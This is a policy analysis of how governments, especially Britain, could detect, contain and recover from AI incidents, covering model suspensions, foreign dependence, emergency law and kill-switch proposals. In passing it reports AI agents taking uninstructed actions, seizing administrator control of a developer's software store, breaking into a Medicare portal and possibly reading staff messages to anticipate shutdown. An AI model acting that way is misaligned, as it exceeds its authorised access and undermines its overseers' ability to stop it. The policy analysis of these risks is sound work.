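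A British minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the suspension had affected customers in the United States and Britain. Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* reports that developers and companies in India had only just begun to experiment with the models. It also quotes Ashish Tandon, who runs the security company Indusface, saying that "hundreds of millions" of people already used the technology. That number is hard to believe for a three-day-old model, but he was right to stress how quickly Anthropic withdrew it, which by his account was within ninety minutes.

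No hospital or public agency appears to have reported that the suspension interrupted a service. This is weak evidence that another suspension would be harmless, because few organisations could have come to rely on Fable in three days and all of Anthropic's other models kept working. The loss of Mythos 5 is more worrying. Its users were vetted organisations, including teams that defend government networks. Even the trusted partners that the Commerce Department exempted had to wait two weeks to get it back.

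Switching to another model can take much longer than changing a setting. Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to check first whether the substitute fits their data-handling rules, promises to customers, validation procedures and any regulations for their sector. Businesses also had to find every tool that called the suspended models, including tools that adopt the newest model automatically. A hospital that starts this work on the evening of a shutdown will probably have to use paper forms for several days. It could instead approve an older model in advance and retest it whenever its main model changes.

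Customers can't fall back on an older model from the same developer if the whole company has to shut down, as it might if AI agents had taken over its servers. Another company's model might work, but every other customer will want it too. If a provider that handles 40% of all demand went offline, the remaining providers would have to increase their output by two-thirds to meet the same demand. Governments could require them to serve hospitals and emergency services first, as American telephone networks already give priority to calls from emergency officials.

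Manual work needs enough staff who still know how to do it. Gruetzemacher counts long-term overdependence on AI as a form of accidental loss of control, because people may lose essential skills or be unable to agree to switch the systems off. He also argues that leaders will be more willing to order drastic containment if they know that society can cope with it. An official can sign a shutdown order much sooner if they already know that the hospitals can manage for 18 days without a model.

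Existing law requires some of this preparation. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks and insurers must have exit plans for technology suppliers that support critical functions and test their continuity plans at least once a year. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act requires councils and NHS hospitals to plan how they would keep working in an emergency. American hospitals need contingency plans for their electronic patient records. These duties cover many kinds of failure, so they probably extend to the loss of a hosted model. Even so, a regulator could usefully ask for a plan that assumes the model is unavailable for weeks.

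### Responders who depend on AI

The people who clean up after an incident may need AI themselves. When commercial models refused to process Hugging Face's attack logs, the company used GLM-5.2 instead. Hugging Face estimated that the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model on its own computers also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company.

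Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, said that no leading AI provider offered legitimate responders a verified way around its safeguards, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. Another security chief called it ironic that Hugging Face had ended up with a Chinese model, which some governments would not accept for sensitive logs.

A shutdown order can put responders in the same position. If a government withdraws a model that security teams rely on, attackers who use open-weight models carry on as before. CISA warned on 30 November that it had responded to numerous incidents in which attackers used AI agents against public bodies and critical infrastructure. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* also cites research by Elastic, a security software vendor, which found that attackers used stolen credentials an average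 of eight minutes after the first infection.

OpenAI's new rules expect staff to pause an activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. That is a big improvement on June, when an alert did not stop the test, but it is still slow compared with an eight-minute attack. Defenders will probably need automated tools to keep up. An order to withdraw a model should therefore exempt vetted security teams from the start, unless the model is attacking the systems they protect.

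### Plans and exercises

CISA held the US government's first exercise on an AI security incident in June 2024. More than 50 specialists from agencies and companies spent four hours at a Microsoft building in Virginia working on a simulated cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*. They practised sharing information and working together, and the exercise fed into a guide for voluntary cooperation that CISA published in January 2025. Four hours is long enough to learn whom to call, but much too short to find out whether an agency could work for weeks without its usual software.

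Researchers have run more exercises about loss of control than governments are known to have run. RAND's *Infinite Potential* draws on 26 games, held between June 2025 and February 2026, in which players responded to crises caused by advanced AI. RAND also ran seven two-hour games about a foreign power exploiting public anger over AI, with former federal officials among the players. These games suggested that state and local officials might have to respond first, without clear communication with federal agencies or a good understanding of the systems involved. That matters for restoration because many hospitals and water companies are local. But RAND initiated the games itself, and the former officials were not rehearsing with the staff and equipment they would have in an emergency.

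AI companies hold exercises too. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and others have worked through scenarios in which an AI system damages banks, telecommunications, or power and water supplies. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises. Companies can use these exercises to practise stopping a model, but a hospital that relies on the model would need to run its own to practise treating patients without it.

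Government plans have begun to define this kind of incident. The practices of October 2026 define a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's controls, and they define a near miss too. Both terms are prefixed with "SI" because an executive order had told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The practices recommend drills and outside auditors, and they include recovery as one of five stages. They exclude actions that an outsider caused by giving an agent hidden instructions, although responders would have to look for much the same footholds afterwards. The practices are voluntary and mainly intended for organisations that train or test agents, so they do little for customers who would have to manage without a model.

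A more useful exercise would involve those customers. A health ministry could cut off a few hospitals' access to their main model for a full working day, with extra staff on hand to keep patients safe. It would time the switch to the fallback, count the errors, and measure how long staff took to enter the day's paper records afterwards. Officials and the developer would then have to decide whether to turn the model back on, using only the evidence they would have in a real incident.

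## What can a country do when the developer and the computers are abroad?

Any government can arrange for a hospital to practise working for a day without its AI model, but few could decide whether the model may run again after a real incident, because the developer and its servers are usually in another country. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey cite an estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. They call these two countries "producer states" and all the others, to varying degrees, "dependent states".

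When an incident harms people and their computers in a country that depends on foreign AI, the model's weights, the logs and the engineers who could stop the model are abroad. Australia could take its Medicare portal offline after an OpenAI agent broke in, but it knew about the break-in only because OpenAI told it.

### What a country can do at home

| Function | Possible at home | Needs a foreign firm or government |
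|---|---|---|
| Detection | Watch the networks of hospitals, utilities and ministries | See warning signs inside the developer's own systems |
| Verification | Examine victims' machines; test models that the public can use or download | Obtain the developer's logs and unreleased models, and interview its staff |
| Disclosure | Require victims to report; penalise a developer that has local assets | Get a report from a developer with nothing in the country |
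| Containment | Disconnect victims' systems, filter traffic, block local use of a model, switch off local copies | Stop copies that run abroad |
| Removal | Rebuild local machines and cancel local credentials | Find copies and accounts abroad |
| Restoration | Restore local services, if necessary with another model on local servers | Bring back a model that runs abroad |

The surest measure is to disconnect the system under attack. On 28 November 2026, Britain's work and pensions ministry said it had taken services offline because of a cyberattack, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). It was investigating with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. Prime Minister Andy Burnham later disclosed that the attackers had used AI tools, though the authorities had not yet identified them. The ministry didn't need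 anyone's permission to disconnect its own computers, but the public lost access to some services.

Blocking a foreign model helps if local criminals are misusing it or local companies' agents run on it. But a British block on ChatGPT would not stop an agent in an American data centre from breaking into a hospital in Leeds. The hospital or its internet provider would have to filter the agent's connections, and the agent could move to another address. Filtering can also affect other services, because many addresses belong to cloud companies with thousands of customers. In 2018, Russia blocked millions of Amazon and Google addresses to stop the messaging service Telegram. This disrupted unrelated businesses, while Telegram kept working for most of its users.

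Italy tried to block a foreign model in January 2025, when its data protection regulator ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had told the regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from the Italian Apple and Google stores, but Italians could still download the weights of its open models and run them.

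A government can also put pressure on a foreign developer that has something to lose in the country. British police and courts can reach the London offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters there. A company without staff or assets in Britain can ignore a British order much more easily. In 2025, Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer a request for information. 4chan refused to pay and sued Ofcom in an American court.

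A government has the most control over copies of a model on its own territory. If a hospital's model runs in a data centre near Slough and the developer is in San Francisco, police can still seize the logs and switch off the servers, but they can't stop the developer's other copies.

Some governments could break into computers abroad. British law, for example, lets the intelligence agencies do this under a warrant. But if the agent is running on an American company's servers, this would mean hacking a company in an allied country. Contacting the US government would probably be faster and would certainly be wiser.

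### Skilled testers, few legal powers

Britain is better prepared than most countries that depend on foreign AI. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) has a budget about eight times that of its American counterpart, which gets around $10 million a year (Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026)). The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also has plenty of practice with real attacks. POST, Parliament's research office, cites the NCSC's 2025 review, which classed 204 of 429 incidents as nationally significant, or about four such incidents a week.

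British law is much weaker. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, points out that AISI is not a regulator and depends on voluntary cooperation, so a company can disagree with its safety assessment and carry on. The committee found ten gaps in British safeguards, including no mandatory incident reporting and no power to restrict or halt a model. It also noted that most leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction.

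A House of Commons select committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, a new regulator, separate from AISI, could pause risky training and tests, block a model's deployment and suspend services. The regulator could stop a developer from serving British customers, but it would need the cooperation of the developer or the American government to pause a training run in Texas.

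The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, had warned about the lack of powers in September 2025. Whittaker summarises the centre's report in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. The report calls safeguards based on companies' voluntary commitments "imperfect and fragile". The centre modelled its plan on Britain's biological security strategy, and the plan aims to anticipate threats, prevent them, prepare for incidents and respond to them. It would give ministers emergency powers to demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to models. Companies would also have to report serious incidents.

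The report's author, Tommy Shaffer Shane, told TIME that its 34 proposals assume the world will have more dangerous models in wider use than anyone would want. That assumption makes the plan realistic for a country that can't control how foreign companies build their models. It also limits what the plan can achieve, because even the proposed emergency powers would depend on a foreign developer's willingness to obey.

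The centre published *How the UK Government can govern the risk of loss of control* on 3 February 2026, according to Longterm Wiki. On 20 February, ministers received two written parliamentary questions about loss of control.

On 5 March, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, answered a parliamentary question about what mechanisms existed to coordinate the UK government's preparations for a loss of control over AI (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). He described AISI's research and a fund of up to £27 million for work on keeping AI systems aligned with human goals, and said the government would legislate where there was evidence of serious gaps. He did not name a plan, a responsible official or an exercise. Plans may exist that he chose not to mention, though they would have been relevant to the question.

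Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, was asked whether the next National Risk Register, the government's public list of emergencies to prepare for, would include loss of control of AI. He answered that the 2025 register treated AI as a chronic risk (Parallel Parliament), meaning a long-term problem, such as antimicrobial resistance, without a single moment of crisis. The register does include sudden cyberattacks on essential services, so officials would have something to work from if an AI agent attacked the electricity grid. They would be less prepared for an attacker that nobody is directing and that only a foreign company can switch off.

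### What the Civil Contingencies Act would allow

Shaffer Shane worries that in an emergency, ministers would rely on laws 20 or 50 years old and find that their levers were "not really attached to anything". The most important of these laws, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, lets ministers make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which includes disruption of health services, communications, or supplies of money, food, water or energy.

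If a foreign developer's agent locked several hospital groups out of their patient records, that would qualify as an emergency. If new rules were also needed urgently, and existing law was inadequate or too slow, ministers could do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do, provided it was proportionate. They could order internet providers to filter the agent's traffic, make British data centres switch off particular servers, requisition equipment, and require the developer's London staff to hand over information.

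The regulations would lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approved them. Approved regulations would still lapse after 30 days, though ministers could make new ones. Anyone who disobeyed would face at most three months in prison or a fine, which might not deter a large company. Even if the regulations named the foreign developer, British police could enforce them only against people, equipment and money in Britain.

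Ministers also could not use the Act for most preparation, because an emergency must have happened or be about to happen. They could not use it to require routine incident reports, tests of unreleased models or a shutdown drill. If OpenAI's staff had told the British government about the agents' message board in May 2026, ministers would have found it hard to argue that an emergency was imminent.

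The centre's claim that the government lacks the necessary powers to intervene is therefore a little too strong for action inside Britain, but correct for action against a developer abroad. Ministers also lack practice in using the powers they have. They did not use them even during the COVID-19 pandemic, relying instead on public health law and new legislation. According to the UK Government's response to the pandemic inquiry, the inquiry recommended a review of whether the Act that grants these powers suits future emergencies. In July 2026 the UK Government (2026) asked for views on that review.

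### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government has started to fill one of these gaps. On 13 October 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute had criticised the minister's latest pledges for containing no new power, timetable or duty on developers. Six days later, the government added a clause on AI to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services.

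Accounts of the clause differ. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and punish those that refuse. The bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if a British energy company or data centre used its model. *Cyber security* (Miller) describes a narrower power to gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

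Smith opposes the clause, while Miller wants stricter rules and runs a company that monitors AI agents, so each has a reason to stress a different side of the clause. Neither describes a power to stop a model. Miller also objects that reporting near misses would remain voluntary, so mandatory reporting would not cover warning signs like those at OpenAI in May and June. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause's practical effect will depend on secondary legislation and a consultation with industry.

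Reaching foreign developers through their British customers is sensible, because a developer that wants to keep those customers has a reason to answer. Smith fears it will delay Britain's access to new models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. But Britain had no law on frontier AI at the time, so such a law cannot have caused those delays. The four-percentage-point gap between Britain and the EU is better evidence for her argument, though other differences between the two markets might explain it.

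The bill was still before Parliament in late November. It would also limit information sharing abroad to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. If the same agent attacked hospitals in Leeds and Osaka, British officials might need a separate legal basis to share what they learned with Japan.

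Other attempts to legislate have made less progress. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes amendments by Lord Tarassenko that would have given AISI statutory powers, but in November the Commons committee still listed the lack of such powers as a gap. In September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence (UnHerd (2026)). The bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI as the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, includes powers to monitor and restrict AI systems. However, its stated purpose is to prevent such development within the United Kingdom, where few of the leading developers train their models. Bills from individual MPs also rarely pass without government support.

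### How prepared are 24 countries?

The broadest comparison of countries' preparations is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026. It covers 24 countries, including the two producer states, and uses only public evidence available by 31 August 2026. Researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, then used the answers to rate it on 22 indicators, each with five tiers from S down to D. They describe a country in tier S or A as having "relatively stable arrangements".

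| Indicator | Countries in tier S or A | What earns an A |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of risks | 16 of 24 | A responsible body and an official risk report, plus regular publication or warnings |
| Incident response | About 40% | An emergency plan that covers AI; arrangements for coordination, review or recovery; and one exercise or real incident since 2024 |
| Cross-border notification and exercises | 7 of 24 | A multinational exercise with an AI scenario, plus an information-sharing agreement or joint warning |
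| Incident reporting | 6 of 24 | An official channel, a legal duty to report and a public record of handling a particular incident |
| Control over deployment | 5 of 24 | Rules on deployment or risk reduction, a way to suspend a system, and at least one actual suspension or restriction since 2024 |

Two-thirds of the countries are reasonably well organised to monitor risks, but only a quarter have stable arrangements for people to report incidents they have experienced. A ministry can publish a risk report on its own, but an incident reporting system needs companies to take part.

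The scoring is quite transparent, because the conference published the conditions for each tier and did not combine the results into a ranking. But an A can mean little in an emergency. A country earns an A for incident response if its emergency plan has a paragraph on AI and names a coordinating ministry, and its officials take part in one half-day exercise. Nobody has to measure how long the officials took to reach a developer in California, or whether the developer answered.

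The indicator for deployment control is closer to a test of real capacity, since a country must have restricted a system to earn an A. But a regulator that suspended a small local chatbot gets the same credit as one that acted against OpenAI. Fewer than 30% of the countries reached tier S or A on a separate indicator that includes cross-border enforcement.

The assessment may also underrate some countries. Researchers recorded "no" when they found no evidence, so secret plans do not count. General laws that never mention AI do not count either, so the assessment excludes the Civil Contingencies Act even though ministers could use it. But France, Germany and Italy get credit for EU rules that the European Commission enforces on their behalf.

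The world as a whole is probably less prepared than the 24 countries in the sample, because 13 of them have high incomes and the researchers took the availability of public information into account when choosing them. Bias is also a concern, because the World Internet Conference is based in Beijing and contributors to its report include Chinese developers such as Alibaba and Baidu. Researchers at Renmin University and Cambridge led the work jointly, and outsiders can check the results against public records, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

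### Would a national model help?

Woodward and Rogoyski are mainly concerned with access. They argue that frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that the country producing it can quickly withdraw access. Their example is the American order on Fable 5, which cut off users in allied countries without warning. The obvious remedy is for a country to build its own models.

They concede that almost no country could afford to keep matching the leading models, because the cost of training one grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. If a country could match today's best model for £1 billion, matching the best model three years from now would cost between £8 billion and £43 billion. A country that stopped paying would soon have an outdated model.

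Their alternative combines several cheaper measures:

- negotiated guarantees of access to foreign models
- domestic control over the computers that run models, even if the models come from abroad
- open-weight models as a fallback
- capability shared among the countries of a region
- long-term investment in skilled people
- better basic cybersecurity

A national model would also be of limited help in responding to an incident. If Britain had its own equivalent of GPT-6 Astra, it still could not read OpenAI's logs or switch off OpenAI's agents. It could use the model to help with its own investigation and to keep services running, but a good open-weight model can do much of that for a tiny fraction of the cost.

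Domestic computers are more useful because local police can reach the copy of the model that serves local hospitals. A government could require essential services to use domestic computers without asking developers to give the state their weights. American cloud companies already run data centres in many countries, but they remain subject to American law, so an order from the US government could still interrupt the service.

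Open-weight models have improved but still lag behind closed ones. In tests by AISI and its American counterpart, the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. Woodward and Rogoyski consider such models more capable and more politically exposed than people often assume. A government that relies on a Chinese model as a fallback might have trouble justifying that choice to its security services or to the US government.

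Negotiated guarantees could cover incidents as well as access. A dependent state could ask a producer state to promise to pass on warnings within a day and to make its developers preserve evidence. Small countries have little to offer in return, so they would do better to negotiate as a group. Britain has more to trade because other countries want AISI's expertise. Burnham said on 30 November that he would open it up to them (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

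Basic cybersecurity is the cheapest measure and the only one a country can take entirely alone. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that the AI-run attacks seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords. Fixing these protects a hospital whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign government or a runaway agent. Such fixes will be less effective if future models become good at finding flaws nobody knows about.

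### Calling another government

For anything beyond its own territory, a dependent state has to ask for help. The existing arrangements oblige other governments to do surprisingly little.

| Arrangement | What it obliges anyone to do | Use on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| US-China AI incident channel | No legal duty to notify, as announced | Some, if both sides use it; none for other countries |
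| International network of AI institutes | Members cooperate on testing but have no duty to report incidents | Informal contacts between experts |
| Budapest Convention on Cybercrime | Members must keep a 24-hour contact point and preserve data on request, with exceptions | Good for saving evidence in a criminal case |
| Mutual legal assistance treaties | Governments must help with each other's criminal investigations, with exceptions | Almost none |

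The United States announced the channel with China on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. It also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments would have to agree on what counts as an incident, which matters more than the name. If an agent from a Chinese laboratory attacked an American bank, officials in Washington could use the channel to ask China about it, and a quick answer might persuade them that the attack was not deliberate.

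A communication channel between governments is useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined. A legal duty to notify doesn't guarantee a response either, but it makes silence harder to justify. A 1971 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours, but there is no equivalent for AI.

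The network of AI institutes was originally about safety, but its name now stresses measurement, evaluation and science. Its members have tested AI agents together, so their staff know one another and have compared methods. This would help them interpret an unfamiliar incident. The World Internet Conference also describes the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries agreed to found in Shanghai in July 2026. Its stated purposes include beneficial, safe and fair AI development, but such general aims do not oblige a member to warn anyone. The conference recommends a common format for reports, specialist contact points in each country, and agreed deadlines for a response.

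Burnham hopes to get further during Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies. He wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027, under which developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts could check how they manage risks. G20 agreements are not legally binding, and the Associated Press notes that President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. The compact could still be useful if it led to a contact list and a joint exercise, neither of which requires a treaty.

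Mutual legal assistance is binding but slow. Police in one country send a formal request for evidence, and the authorities in the other review it and, if necessary, get a court order. In 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama estimated that the United States took about ten months on average to answer a request. At that pace, if an AI agent attacked British hospitals on 1 March, the developer's logs might arrive around New Year. If the developer were in California and the servers in the Netherlands, British police would have to ask two governments.

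Since 2022, an agreement has let British investigators send orders for some data directly to American companies. The British government predicted that this would cut the wait from up to two years to weeks or days. But the agreement is meant for data that companies hold for their users, in cases of serious crime, and British orders may not target people or companies in the United States. It probably would not cover OpenAI's records of its own tests.

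These criminal procedures also assume that there is a crime. Under Britain's main hacking law, a person commits an offence only if they know the access is unauthorised. If an AI agent broke into a hospital and nobody at the developer intended or knew about it, there might be no offence to investigate. Police could still open an inquiry to find out what the staff knew, and they should quickly ask for the evidence to be preserved. Under the Budapest Convention, a country that agrees to such a request must keep the data for at least 60 days, which gives the requesting country time to submit a formal request for it. About 80 countries have joined the convention, including the United States, but China has not.

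## Which functions should a state hold itself, and what limits should bind them?

A government that needs help from abroad has to accept whatever is offered, but one with the developer on its own territory can choose how much of the response to run itself. Its options range from leaving everything to the company to employing its own investigators, engineers and clean-up crews.

Several arguments support a larger public role, but not all of them support the same role. Some show only that someone other than the developer should do the work.

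### Why not leave it to the developer?

A developer that investigates an incident is judging its own conduct. OpenAI's staff let a suspicious test continue in June 2026, and the company later decided which evidence to keep. Someone with no stake in the outcome would probably have been more cautious.

The specialists who oversee developers could work for private bodies instead of the state. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that developers volunteer for oversight by such bodies, which would check that they meet a heightened standard of care. In return, developers would get protection from lawsuits over users' misuse of their systems. Private bodies can pay specialists market salaries. But a careless developer can decline to join, and if developers can choose among several bodies, each body has a reason to be lenient.

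In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American schemes for enforcing security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They expect AI developers' compliance to be high if the government enforces the standards and medium to low if industry runs the scheme, but they also expect government enforcement to burden companies most. These are informed judgements, not measurements, and they concern everyday security rather than emergencies.

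Officials can have conflicts of interest too. A ministry that investigated an incident caused by its own AI agents would be judging itself. The argument therefore supports an investigator independent of both the developer and any department that uses or promotes its models.

The developer may also have lost control of its own systems. By early July, OpenAI's agents had administrator control of an internal software store. If agents can also read staff messages, they can learn how the company plans to respond. A security company or cloud provider could keep a separate means of stopping them, so the government need not do this itself. But the contractor may not know whose instructions to follow, because an agent that controls the chief executive's email could tell it not to act. Someone outside the developer therefore needs the authority to overrule the developer's instructions. A government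 official is the obvious choice, provided that the agents haven't also gained access to the government's systems.

A company also has too little reason to stop when most of the harm would fall on others. Suppose pausing a model for a day costs its developer $5 million, and letting it run carries a 2% chance of $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $20 million, so the developer should pause the model. But if it expects to pay only a tenth of any damage, its own expected loss is $2 million, which is less than the cost of pausing. Stricter liability would make the developer bear more of the damage, but courts take years and a company can't pay more than it owns. Officials don't bear the full consequences of their decisions either, and voters are more likely to blame a minister for a disaster than for an unnecessary shutdown.

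The most convincing reason for state control is that third parties may need to be compelled. A developer can ask a data centre to disconnect somebody else's server, and many operators would agree, but only the state can lawfully force one that refuses. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that authorities in the EU responsible for removing a system from the market can sometimes ask other companies to restrict the interfaces through which customers reach it. *The Law of Stop* recommends emergency authority to order infrastructure operators to interrupt a system.

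The same article examines how often anyone stops a harmful system. Two language models from different laboratories classified about 1,400 incidents, and the analysis kept 1,213. Nobody stopped the system in about 80% of these, though the true share may be lower because incidents that somebody stopped early are less likely to enter a database. Where a stop was possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, but mostly technical for physical harms and for agents. This suggests that new legal powers would do little about agents unless someone also built the technical means to stop them.

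### How a government power could make things worse

Kevin Frazier, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that fear of AI will make emergency powers normal before there is an emergency. Lawmakers wrote many American state emergency laws with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, but the laws cover any man-made event that threatens life or property. They let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property. States limited these powers only after governors had used them during the COVID-19 pandemic. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had allowed indefinite extensions, and Pennsylvania's voters capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them.

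The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives critics a more recent example. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) objects that the order began with a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary and that the government published no independent validation. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on how its models would be used. Rozenshtein adds that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. None of this proves a political motive, but a government can't easily dispel the suspicion without publishing evidence.

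The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asks whether officials can now shut down a laboratory whenever someone reports a vulnerability. Some supporters of regulation are just as critical. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a Transformer article by a supporter of earlier attempts at AI oversight, calls export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" available. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) finds it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

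Lieu, who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, draws the opposite lesson from June. He argues that Washington had to improvise because it had no graduated options, and that an emergency is the wrong time to invent procedure. Rasser thinks a statutory agency would be harder to capture than a system where outcomes depend on which chief executive can phone which cabinet secretary. He would give the agency's leaders fixed, staggered terms and fund it through Congress rather than industry fees.

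That is a good reply, but a new law doesn't remove the old powers, so a government that wanted to punish a company could still choose the power with the fewest restraints. Congress would also have to stop officials from using export controls in place of the new procedure.

Adam Thierer of R Street doubts that a shutdown power would work in an emergency. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he says the government is very unlikely to be able to use the bill to solve a cyber intrusion immediately. He also expects companies to do only the legal minimum instead of competing on safety, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz, who runs Evoke Security, compares a universal switch to shutting down the internet globally.

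However, a power can be worth having even if it fails in the worst cases. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own servers, where an order to stop would probably have worked. Competition on safety also didn't stop OpenAI from resuming its tests two days after it found agents in control of the software store. But Thierer is right to worry about complacency. If companies pass a shutdown test every year, ministers may assume that they are prepared, even though the test doesn't cover copies on other people's computers. Axios points out that researchers don't yet know whether humans can stop a system designed to evade them.

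Governments are also short of people who can judge an AI emergency. Rasser puts CAISI's staff at roughly 30 and cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would need about $84 million a year, several times CAISI's current budget. He proposes borrowing specialists from the National Security Agency and national laboratories, and allowing higher pay. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, so its staff could often compare a new claim with earlier results, but they would have none for a model its developer never submitted, such as the main one in the July breach. Contractors could help, though many of those with the right skills also work for the developers.

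Finally, a compulsory shutdown mechanism could attract attackers. Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) warns of new dangers to critical infrastructure. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares the bill to an encryption chip that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. The article says researchers soon found a flaw that let unauthorised people exploit that access, but the flaw that the computer scientist Matt Blaze published in 1994 actually let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. Blaze's finding is better evidence that a compulsory mechanism may fail when officials need it than that attackers will take it over.

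An attacker who could trigger a shutdown could cut off hospitals and banks. But developers can already switch off their own services, as Anthropic did in June, so the law need not create a new mechanism for attackers to exploit. Officials could send an order that the company's staff confirm by calling a known number. This approach offers less protection if every company has to install the same mechanism, because a single flaw would then expose them all. It also doesn't work for automatic breakers, which have to act without a phone call.

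### What can the state hand over?

Private specialists can do most of the work in a response. The state's role is mainly to make decisions and to have enough expertise to tell whether the specialists have done their work properly.

| Function | Firms or contractors can do | The state should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Monitor systems and sort alerts | Decide what developers must monitor; keep someone on duty to receive warnings |
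| Verification | Examine logs, test models and rerun events | Appoint the investigators, secure their access and publish the findings |
| Disclosure | Store and organise records | Require reports and demand evidence |
| Containment | Isolate servers, cancel credentials and shut down models | Compel those who refuse; choose which services to interrupt |
| Removal | Search and rebuild machines | Require owners to search; authorise entry to their systems |
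| Restoration | Repair services and restart models in stages | Set priorities between sectors; declare the emergency over |

**The decision to compel.** A private body should not decide to use force against another company, because that company can't vote it out and may compete with it. In 1936, the US Supreme Court struck down a law partly because it let coal producers and miners' representatives set wages and hours for rival companies. Amazon was right to report a suspected flaw in Anthropic's model, but letting Amazon order the shutdown would have been unacceptable.

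The state can still make this decision in advance, by setting the conditions that trip an automatic breaker. The law can also let almost anyone stop a system when a mistaken stop does little harm. *The Law of Stop* gives the example of an escalator, which any passer-by may halt with its red button. Any engineer on duty should likewise be able to stop an internal AI test without asking a manager.

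People who are allowed to stop something dangerous may still fail to do so. In February 2026, a man's clothes caught in an escalator at a station near Boston. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, although the stop button was marked and nobody needed permission to press it. He died ten days later. A company that gives its engineers the right to stop a test should therefore make them practise stopping one.

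**Somebody who answers to the public should choose between competing harms, preferably by following priorities that a legislature has already debated.** A contractor might estimate that suspending a model will delay 200 operations and that leaving it on carries a 5% chance of an attack on the water supply, but it has no special knowledge of how to weigh one against the other. The June order shows why both harms matter. CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic policy, argues that the order was meant to prevent cyberattacks but ended up hurting cyber defenders. In the first minutes the developer may have to make the choice itself, and an official can then confirm or reverse it.

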